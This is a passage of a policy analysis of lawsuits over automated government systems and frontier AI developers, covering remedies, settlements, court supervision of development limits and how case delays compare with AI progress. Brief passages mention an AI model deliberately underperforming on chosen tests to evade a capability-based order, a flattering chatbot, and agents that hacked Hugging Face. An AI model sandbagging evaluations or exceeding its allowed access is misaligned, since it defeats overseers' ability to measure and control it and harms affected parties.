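Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which it began using in October 2013. The software looked for differences between what workers and employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings across a whole quarter, so that someone who lost a job halfway through seemed to have been working while claiming benefits. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking when their benefits ended. If the worker did not reply within ten days, the software could find that she had committed fraud, without any staff reviewing the case.

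The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $5,000 might have to repay it plus another $20,000 and interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when this happened.

The usually quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an early state review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software made alone. A fuller review in 2017 found error rates of 85% for such findings and 44% for those in which staff played some part. These rates cover only people the agency accused of fraud, not everyone who claimed benefits. Human involvement apparently helped, but a 44% error rate is still terrible for fraud accusations.

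In late summer 2015, the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases on its own. Workers and a trade union had sued in federal court that April, journalists had reported on the false accusations, and federal officials were asking questions. No judge had ordered the change, and it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a 2017 settlement that required the state to review old fraud findings and keep people involved in new ones. By August 2017, the state had refunded about $21 million.

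In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in September 2015, Grant Bauserman and two others sought compensation, saying that the state had taken their money without due process. The state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline for notifying it of their claims. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months ran from the date the state took the money, which saved two of the three plaintiffs' claims. The state then argued that nobody could get damages for a breach of Michigan's constitution unless a statute allowed it. The court rejected that argument by four votes to three in July 2022, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million.

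The automated fraud findings had stopped around the time *Bauserman* began, so the case did not end them. But the ruling made future mistakes more expensive for the state, because Michigan residents can now sometimes get damages when the state violates their constitutional rights. Before the ruling, a state agency might have expected only to return the money it had wrongly taken.

### The Anthropic copyright settlement

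The frontier developer that made the largest payment in these cases did not have to change its models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. He then let the case over those copies proceed as a class action.

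The class action exposed Anthropic to damages of up to about $72 billion. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, and the settlement eventually covered roughly 480,000 books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before costs. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

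Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded from two online libraries. It did not have to delete, retrain or stop selling Claude. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct, so they can still sue over future copying or Claude's output.

The settlement gives developers a good reason to buy books instead of downloading stolen ones, but no reason to make a model safer. Anthropic could also afford it, because investors had valued the company at $183 billion in the month it announced the deal.

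### Deleting data and models

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had already gone out of business. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures.

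The FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The agency's order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms or products it had developed from them. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that such orders are especially relevant to chatbot companies, but that it is technically hard to confirm that a company has destroyed everything. Enforcement agencies often lack the staff and skills to check.

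These were small or specialized systems. A frontier model learns from trillions of words, and nobody can neatly remove the influence of one source. A judge would have to choose between ordering the whole model destroyed, including what it had learned lawfully, and relying on "unlearning" methods, which can leave traces of the material behind. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it asked the court to order the company's models destroyed. A judge might well find that disproportionate to the harm, particularly if money could compensate the newspaper.

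Deletion also depends on how the company got its data. These precedents would give a court no reason to order the destruction of a model trained entirely on lawfully obtained data, even if the model were extremely dangerous.

### Verdicts against social media companies

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children. The same month, a California jury held Meta and Google liable for a young user's addiction to social media and awarded $6 million. Both sums are small for these companies. Meta took in $164.5 billion in 2024, so the New Mexico verdict was less than its average daily revenue that year.

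The verdicts had more influence as a warning of what thousands of similar claims might cost. Meta, Google and other companies settled a school district's claims in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* (2026). In June, Meta made age-appropriate content the default on teenagers' accounts, and Snap gave parents more control over their children's accounts. The timing suggests that litigation contributed, but legislators were also pressing for similar changes, and a Senate committee had approved a child safety bill in May.

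The link between a remedy and a change in conduct is clearer when a settlement requires the change. In April Roblox, a games platform popular with children, agreed with Nevada's attorney general to check the age of all its users. Nevada can take Roblox to court if it fails to do so. Meta reached a settlement with the states in August, too recently for anyone to know whether it has made teenagers safer.

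### What past settlements suggest

Chapman and colleagues examined nearly 100 court orders and settlements for lessons that might apply to social media and chatbots. The orders and settlements came from FTC cases and from litigation over technology, gambling, public health and civil rights. The researchers also interviewed lawyers and experts and discussed a draft with more than 60 people over two days.

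They conclude that money alone is unlikely to make products much safer, and that lasting change usually takes both payments and court-ordered changes in conduct. They prefer orders that ban a harmful feature or make the safe setting the default, since few people change their settings. They do not recommend relying on staff training, a standard part of FTC settlements, because it has not been shown to improve product design. Asking users for consent also does little, because people who see constant requests stop reading them.

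They also want an independent monitor who can inspect records, interview employees and commission audits. The company would have to keep measuring harm, partly by withholding design changes from one group of users for at least a year and comparing that group with everyone else. That would be a good way to find out whether a new feature was hurting people, but a judge would need to exempt urgent safety fixes so that the comparison group still received them.

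Some settlements have also made secret evidence public by requiring tobacco, opioid and e-cigarette companies to give internal documents to public archives, which researchers and journalists still use. A settlement with a frontier developer could likewise require it to release documents from its safety tests, except for trade secrets and details that would help someone build a weapon.

The study's cases are not a representative sample, because the researchers chose ones that seemed relevant to technology companies. They mostly compared what the orders required and did not measure how much harm each one prevented. They acknowledge that monitors have had uneven results in police departments and that compliance programmes can become box-ticking exercises. One of the organizations behind the study, Tech Justice Law, also represents people suing chatbot companies, so it has an interest in persuading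 judges to order stronger remedies.

### Safety changes during the chatbot lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products while families were suing them. On the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, shortly after two more families sued. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

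OpenAI responded just as quickly to the Raines. On the day they sued in August 2025, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September. The controls let parents link their accounts to their children's and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

Companies rarely build such features in a few days, so some of this work had probably begun before the lawsuits. OpenAI had also withdrawn an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, after users complained and months before the Raines sued. When Character.AI excluded teenagers from open-ended chats, the FTC had already opened an inquiry, California had passed its law on companion chatbots, and two senators had just proposed banning such chatbots for minors. The company cited news reports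 and questions from regulators, though as a defendant it had a reason not to say that a lawsuit made it change its product.

The content of OpenAI's changes is better evidence of the lawsuit's influence than their timing. The Raines had asked for parental controls, age checks and alerts to parents, and OpenAI introduced or announced versions of all three within weeks. They had also asked for regular audits by an independent monitor, which OpenAI did not offer that autumn. The lawsuit probably made OpenAI move faster and influenced what it did first, but OpenAI kept control over judging whether the changes worked.

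In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. Without that rule, a company's lawyers might advise it to leave a dangerous product unchanged until after the trial. But nobody can enforce a voluntary change. If parental controls drove away too many users, OpenAI could weaken them without asking a judge, unless a statute or settlement required it to keep them.

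### Apple's case against OpenAI

A court can restrain a frontier developer quickly when the forbidden conduct is easy to describe. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of using former Apple employees to obtain trade secrets for its planned consumer devices. OpenAI denies the accusation. Apple asked for a preliminary injunction within weeks of suing, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

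On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents early and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken," according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using the secrets, but that inspecting every device and file store containing them sounded like a "huge ask," according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

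Mendes (2026) reports in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged Apple trade secrets while the case continues. OpenAI also agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

Apple had advantages that few plaintiffs in a safety case would have. Trade secret law expressly allows injunctions, Apple could point to particular files and employees, and it had plenty of money. Complying with an injunction would also do OpenAI little harm if, as it says, it does not want Apple's secrets, whereas an order to stop developing better models would threaten its whole business.

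### Supervising an order to stop development

The nonprofits suing in San Francisco want a halt to the development of more capable models. To order one, a judge would first have to define "more capable," because American courts generally cannot punish a company for disobeying an order unless the order makes clear what it forbids.

The judge could limit the computation used in training, perhaps to 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold above which SB 53, California's AI safety statute, applies to a model. A monitor can count calculations, but the count does not measure what a model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a company could stay within the limit and build a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. It could also make an existing model more useful by giving it better tools or more time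 to work on each problem.

A limit based on test scores would be closer to what the plaintiffs care about. But a developer may not know a model's scores until after training it, and by then may already have broken the order. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the chosen tests. A ban on all training would be clearer, but it would also prevent the developer from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault.

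Checking compliance would be difficult but possible. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide from an inspector with access to the data centres. It is harder to tell training from ordinary use, because the same chips can do both. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, a large share of the computation goes to running the model, much as a customer would. A monitor would need the company's records of what each group of chips was doing, and engineers who could tell whether those records were complete. Employees might also report violations.

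Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement with the US government created a committee of three technical experts, who worked at the company and could inspect its source code. The settlement required Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft took so long to write adequate documents that the court overseeing the settlement moved the end date for parts of it from 2007 to 2011. The committee could identify what was missing but could not make Microsoft finish on time. Its task was easier than supervising a halt to AI development, because outsiders could test the documents by trying to use them.

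A court order restricting an open model has to come before the developer publishes the weights. After that, a judge can still forbid the company to publish more and can bind people who knowingly help it disobey. But the order doesn't bind people unconnected to the company who have already downloaded the weights, and they can copy them or train the model further.

An American court can forbid a company under its authority to train models abroad as well as at home, so the company could not avoid the order by moving the work to a data centre in another country. But judges can change or lift an injunction when circumstances change significantly, and a company would certainly ask for that if a Chinese rival not bound by the order overtook it.

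Narrower orders, such as a ban on testing agents online, would be easier to supervise, because an inspector could check the network connections. A judge could also forbid a developer to release a model until an outside laboratory had tested it, and the inspector could check the date of the laboratory's report. Neither order would stop a company from building a more capable model.

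## Delay: how long cases take and what happens meanwhile

An order against a frontier developer has to come while the model it concerns is still in use. Eight lawsuits over government software show how long courts have taken with simpler systems. The delay has four parts: the time before anyone sues, the wait for a first binding order, the wait for the case to end, and the time the government then takes to change what it does.

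### Eight cases compared

In the table, a settlement counts as the first binding order if no judge had ordered a change before it.

| Case | Introduction to lawsuit | Lawsuit to first binding order | First order to final outcome | Outcome to actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | 6 months (July 2011 to Jan 2012) | 26 months (to Mar 2014) | 34 months (to Jan 2017) | Over 8 years, unfinished in Nov 2025 |
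| Houston teacher scores | About 3 years (2011 to Apr 2014) | 41 months (to Oct 2017) | None, since the settlement ended the case | Change came first, in 2016 |
| Arkansas care hours | 12 months (Jan 2016 to Jan 2017) | About 1 month (to Feb 2017) | 15 months (to May 2018) | About 8 months (to early 2019) |
| Tennessee Medicaid | 12 months (Mar 2019 to Mar 2020) | No order yet, but a ruling against the state after 53 months (Aug 2024) | Unfinished in Mar 2026 | Not yet known |
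| SyRI | About 3½ years (2014 to Mar 2018) | 23 months (to Feb 2020) | 2 months (to Apr 2020) | None, since use ended with the ruling |
| Bridges | 17 months (May 2017 to Oct 2018) | 22 months (to Aug 2020) | None, since the ruling ended the case | About 19 months (new national guidance, Mar 2022) |
| Robodebt | 43 months (July 2015 to Feb 2019) | 9 months (to Nov 2019) | 79 months (to June 2026) | Change came first, by eight days |
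| MiDAS | 18 months (Oct 2013 to Apr 2015) | 22 months (to Feb 2017) | 68 months (to Oct 2022) | Change came first, in late summer 2015 |

The Idaho order of March 2014 covered everyone in the programme, but the judge had protected the named plaintiffs earlier. The Arkansas row covers the state lawsuit, although two people had already sued in federal court in 2016. The Robodebt and MiDAS rows each combine more than one lawsuit.

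The time from the software's introduction to the first order ranged from 13 months in Arkansas to more than six years in Houston. The median was nearly four years, if Tennessee's ruling counts as an order. Eight well-known cases are not a random sample, so the median is only a rough guide.

### What explains the range

People sue sooner when they know what has happened to them. The Idaho families got letters with lower budgets and were in court within six months. SyRI's subjects usually didn't know that the government had flagged them, and campaign groups took more than three years to sue. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe the same problem in Britain, where the government published no systematic information about the decisions it automated. Campaigners had to rely on anecdotes and freedom of information requests, and might discover a fault only after it had affected thousands of people.

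The wait for an order depends largely on what the judge has to find out. In Arkansas, the judge only had to compare the state's public notice with its new rule. The Tennessee plaintiffs had to prove how a large computer system handled dozens of eligibility categories. They sued on 19 March 2020, according to Law360's *A.M.C. et al v. Smith*, just as the pandemic began. The Tennessee Justice Center says the pandemic delayed the case because federal law required the state to keep almost everyone enrolled. That part of the delay did less damage than it might seem, since few people could lose their insurance during it. The trial took place in November 2023, and the judge ruled nine months later.

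Disputes over money take the longest to resolve. Australia and Michigan stopped the worst practices within ten months of the first lawsuit, then spent years arguing over what they owed the people they had wrongly accused.

Governments can also stop using software much faster than they can replace it. Idaho's 2017 settlement set a goal of finishing a new budget system within 24 months, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. The state missed that goal and asked for a deadline of January 2023, then asked for January 2024 after the pandemic began. The plaintiffs wanted it to finish in 120 days. The judge chose June 2022, but the state missed that deadline too, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

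The Idaho families were fairly well protected in the meantime because the settlement kept their benefits at the earlier, higher level until the new system was ready. By 2016, the judge's injunction was restoring about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. For someone who needs a nurse, an early order that preserves her care may matter more than how long the case takes.

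### Two fast results

The British government scrapped a visa algorithm about two months after campaigners sued. The Home Office, which runs immigration, used the software to rate applications green, amber or red, and officials checked the red ones more closely. Applicants from certain countries automatically got a red rating. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

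A country could be on that list partly because officials had previously refused its citizens visas. At the reported rates, officials would refuse about 514 of every 1,000 red applicants and 5 of every 1,000 green ones. The 514 refusals would then help keep the applicants' countries on the list. Some red applicants may have had weaker cases to begin with, but the government could not tell how much of the gap its own ratings had caused.

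In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the Home Office's visa algorithm with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit, according to Trendall's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). They argued that the algorithm discriminated by nationality and was irrational because its reasoning was circular. On 3 August, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using it, but denied that it was discriminatory. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"* quotes a promise to complete a redesign by 30 October. The Home Office also agreed to disclose its assessments of how any new system would affect equality and data protection, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020).

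The lawsuit was fast, but it came after about five years of ratings. Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm* reports that the Home Office had used the algorithm since 2015. The campaigners had been preparing their challenge since at least October 2019. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but no judge ruled on the arguments, so other departments had no precedent to follow.

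Anthropic got its preliminary injunction against the US defense department even faster, 17 days after it sued. In both cases, the plaintiffs wanted a government to stop doing something it could easily stop. The Home Office could have officials sort applications without the software, and the defense department could still choose another supplier. The main evidence was also in official documents, so nobody had to establish how a complicated model behaved.

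A plaintiff who wants to halt AI development has few of these advantages. One who wants a company to stop making a particular false claim about its product has a much better chance of getting a quick order.

### How far AI advances during a case

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

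At that rate, a 12-month case spans about 3.3 doublings (12 ÷ 3.6), so the best models at the end of the case could complete tasks about ten times as long as the best models could at the start. A 36-month case spans ten doublings, a factor of 1,024. In the 17 days before Anthropic's injunction, task length would have increased by about 11%.

The thousandfold figure depends on the recent trend continuing for three years. METR earlier estimated that the long-run trend was one doubling every six or seven months, which would give a 35- to 64-fold increase over 36 months. The recent rate does not seem to result from how METR timed its human testers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Changes of up to 10% would still put the 36-month increase anywhere between about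 550-fold and 2,200-fold.

It is also unclear what a thousandfold increase would mean in practice. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a model with a horizon a thousand times longer would complete tasks that take a person about 14 working years. Most human projects that long involve other people, but METR's tasks are self-contained. In a post for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors warned that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught." They added that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that can be automated, and that horizons for some tasks involving a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

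Equal multiples of a model's time horizon may not be equally hard to reach. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress has also been weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

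Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to argue that the trend greatly exaggerates what models can do in real work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 at an 80% success rate, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work. The exact ratio is doubtful because Naam had to convert scores from another index into task lengths. But a gap that large is a good reason not to treat METR's figures as a measure of how much work AI can do outside a test.

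We can infer even less about risk from the trend, because nobody has shown that the probability or severity of harm rises in proportion to the time horizon. A model that can work alone for longer might do more damage before anyone notices, and could help a criminal with more of a plan, but safeguards might improve as well. Other harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's despair, do not depend on the time horizon.

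Technical evidence can go out of date before a judge uses it. Suppose a plaintiff's experts test a developer's best model and find that it cannot break into a well-protected network. If the trial is three years later, their finding will probably reveal little about the models the developer is selling by then. Evidence about past conduct lasts much longer. A court in 2029 can still examine whether a company lied or ignored a warning from its staff in 2026, as long as somebody has kept the records. A judge can help by ordering the developer to preserve the version of the model at issue, so that experts can still test it after the developer stops selling it.

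### Wilf-Townsend's argument

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in May 2026 that delay can also affect who wins. His argument has five steps:

1. The main legal questions were already fairly obvious soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One was whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission.
2. Courts have been slow to answer them. By one count, plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and many of these had become stuck on questions such as which court should hear the case.
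3. Meanwhile, companies have invested enormous sums. The amount that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 was about the size of Sweden's economy.
4. The law is uncertain enough for a judge to write a plausible ruling for either side.
5. A judge who has that choice will hesitate to make a ruling that could wreck a large industry.

If he is right, a company can improve its chances just by growing while the case continues. He does not think delay always favours AI companies. A business that wants to use AI in health care may decide against it because nobody knows who would be liable for a mistake, and a slow court prolongs that uncertainty. A long wait would also have hurt Anthropic if the judge had denied its request for an injunction.

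The first three steps are well supported. The fourth is plausible, since fair use depends on weighing several factors. The last is the weakest, because a judge can often rule against an industry without destroying it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wins does not automatically get an injunction. A judge could therefore rule that training infringed copyright and make the developer pay, but let it keep its models.

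Copyright damages limit that flexibility. A plaintiff who chooses statutory damages is normally entitled to at least $750 for each infringed work. The publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). If each work qualified separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, and the maximum for deliberate infringement would be $1.62 trillion. A judge facing damages that large might well look for a reason to find no infringement.

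### The OpenAI copyright litigation

The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued in December. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that a dozen similar cases were brought together before Judge Stein in April 2025. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide the main questions without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. More than three years after the Authors Guild sued, he had not ruled on fair use, and an appeal would probably follow his ruling.

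According to Wilf-Townsend, the Times case had more than 1,300 entries on its docket, the court's list of filings and orders, by May 2026. In the first months of that year, the docket went from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, while Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

Some of the outside briefs support his argument. The US government told Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Khosla Ventures, an investment firm, also backed OpenAI. But the publishers had powerful supporters too, including the record industry's trade association, the screenwriters' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The briefs show that much depends on the ruling, but they aren't evidence that Stein will give in to pressure.

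The delay also helped the publishers. Much of it came from disputes over evidence, through which they obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations that they could not have used if Stein had ruled in 2024. A quick ruling on thin evidence might have favoured OpenAI.

Earlier rulings don't settle the matter. In February 2025, a judge rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, a small company that had already closed. Four months later, Judge Alsup accepted Anthropic's fair use defence for training its model. Wilf-Townsend would predict this pattern, but the cases also differed in substance, because Ross had copied a legal publisher's material to build a competing legal search engine, while Anthropic's model did not simply substitute for the books it was trained on. Alsup also let the piracy claim against Anthropic proceed despite the huge damages at stake. Even if OpenAI wins in Stein's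 court, that would not prove that delay caused the win, since he might have ruled the same way in 2023.

The argument is stronger in a case like the one in San Francisco. The nonprofits there want to stop new models altogether, so a judge could not easily protect the companies' investments by awarding money instead. If the trial is in 2029, the companies will have had three more years to build data centres, hire people and find customers who depend on them.

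### What happens before a ruling

A lawsuit can affect a company long before a judge decides it. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit. In July 2023 it also agreed to pay the Associated Press for news articles, and in May 2024 it made a similar agreement with News Corp, though no court had ruled that it needed permission to use them. Licences provide reliable access to articles as well as protection from lawsuits, so the threat of liability was probably only part of the reason.

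However, the threat of a lawsuit works only if the company thinks it might lose. If Wilf-Townsend is right that judges become more reluctant as an industry grows, companies will eventually notice, and the threat will weaken even if no court has ruled. The effect of past lawsuits on small AI companies may therefore be a poor guide to how much lawsuits will influence the largest ones.

A slow ruling can also be useful if it answers a question that will come up again. An appeals court's decision on whether training is fair use would guide trial judges in its region for every later model trained in a similar way, however capable. The same is true of a decision on whether a chatbot is a product. But a finding that one model had inadequate safeguards does not establish that its successor's safeguards are also inadequate, so plaintiffs might have to prove this again for each new model.

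### Ways to speed up cases

Wilf-Townsend points out that judges could move faster without any new law. They often postpone a legal question until the parties have gathered all the evidence, even if only some of it matters. A judge could instead identify the question that most affects the rest of the case, limit discovery to the evidence needed to answer it, and let the losing side appeal immediately. The judge in the Ross case allowed an appeal on fair use before any trial. This approach would work best for disputes about what the law means, but it could backfire in a safety case, where the plaintiff depends on discovery.

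Setting an early trial date can help too. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, the judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025 but offered an expedited trial. The jury reached its verdict 21 months after Musk filed the case in federal court, about a year less than the median wait for a civil trial. Musk and OpenAI could both afford enough lawyers to keep up, but a family suing a frontier developer might find a short schedule harder to manage than the company would.

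Legislators can shorten a case by deciding in advance which court will hear it. In 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, and it sent any challenge to the law straight to an appeals court. TikTok sued that May, and the Supreme Court upheld the law eight months later. The same method would suit a developer's challenge to an AI licensing decision, where judges would mostly work from an agency's file, but not a wrongful death case, which needs witnesses and a jury.

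Court-appointed experts could save time on technical disputes, such as the one over OpenAI's data and logs. An independent engineer with access to the systems might have determined within a few weeks what the company could search and produce. Courts would need a list of qualified, independent people ready before a dispute began. Appointing someone late helps much less, as in Idaho, where the special master was appointed twelve years after the families sued.

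Wilf-Townsend's proposals for legislators, which include independent auditors and bright lines for liability, would leave courts less to decide. A bright line would make cases quicker because the judge would only have to decide whether the company had crossed it. But a line based on a technical measure, such as the computation used in training, may need frequent updating if models keep improving at their present rate. An agency could update it faster than a legislature, though developers could still challenge each change in court.

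None of these changes would help before anyone sues, a period that lasted about a year and a half in the table's median case. Governments could shorten it by publishing a list of the automated systems they use and telling people when one has affected a decision about them. For frontier developers, the equivalent would be prompt public reports of serious incidents. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the nonprofits could cite the incident in court four months later because the public already knew about it.
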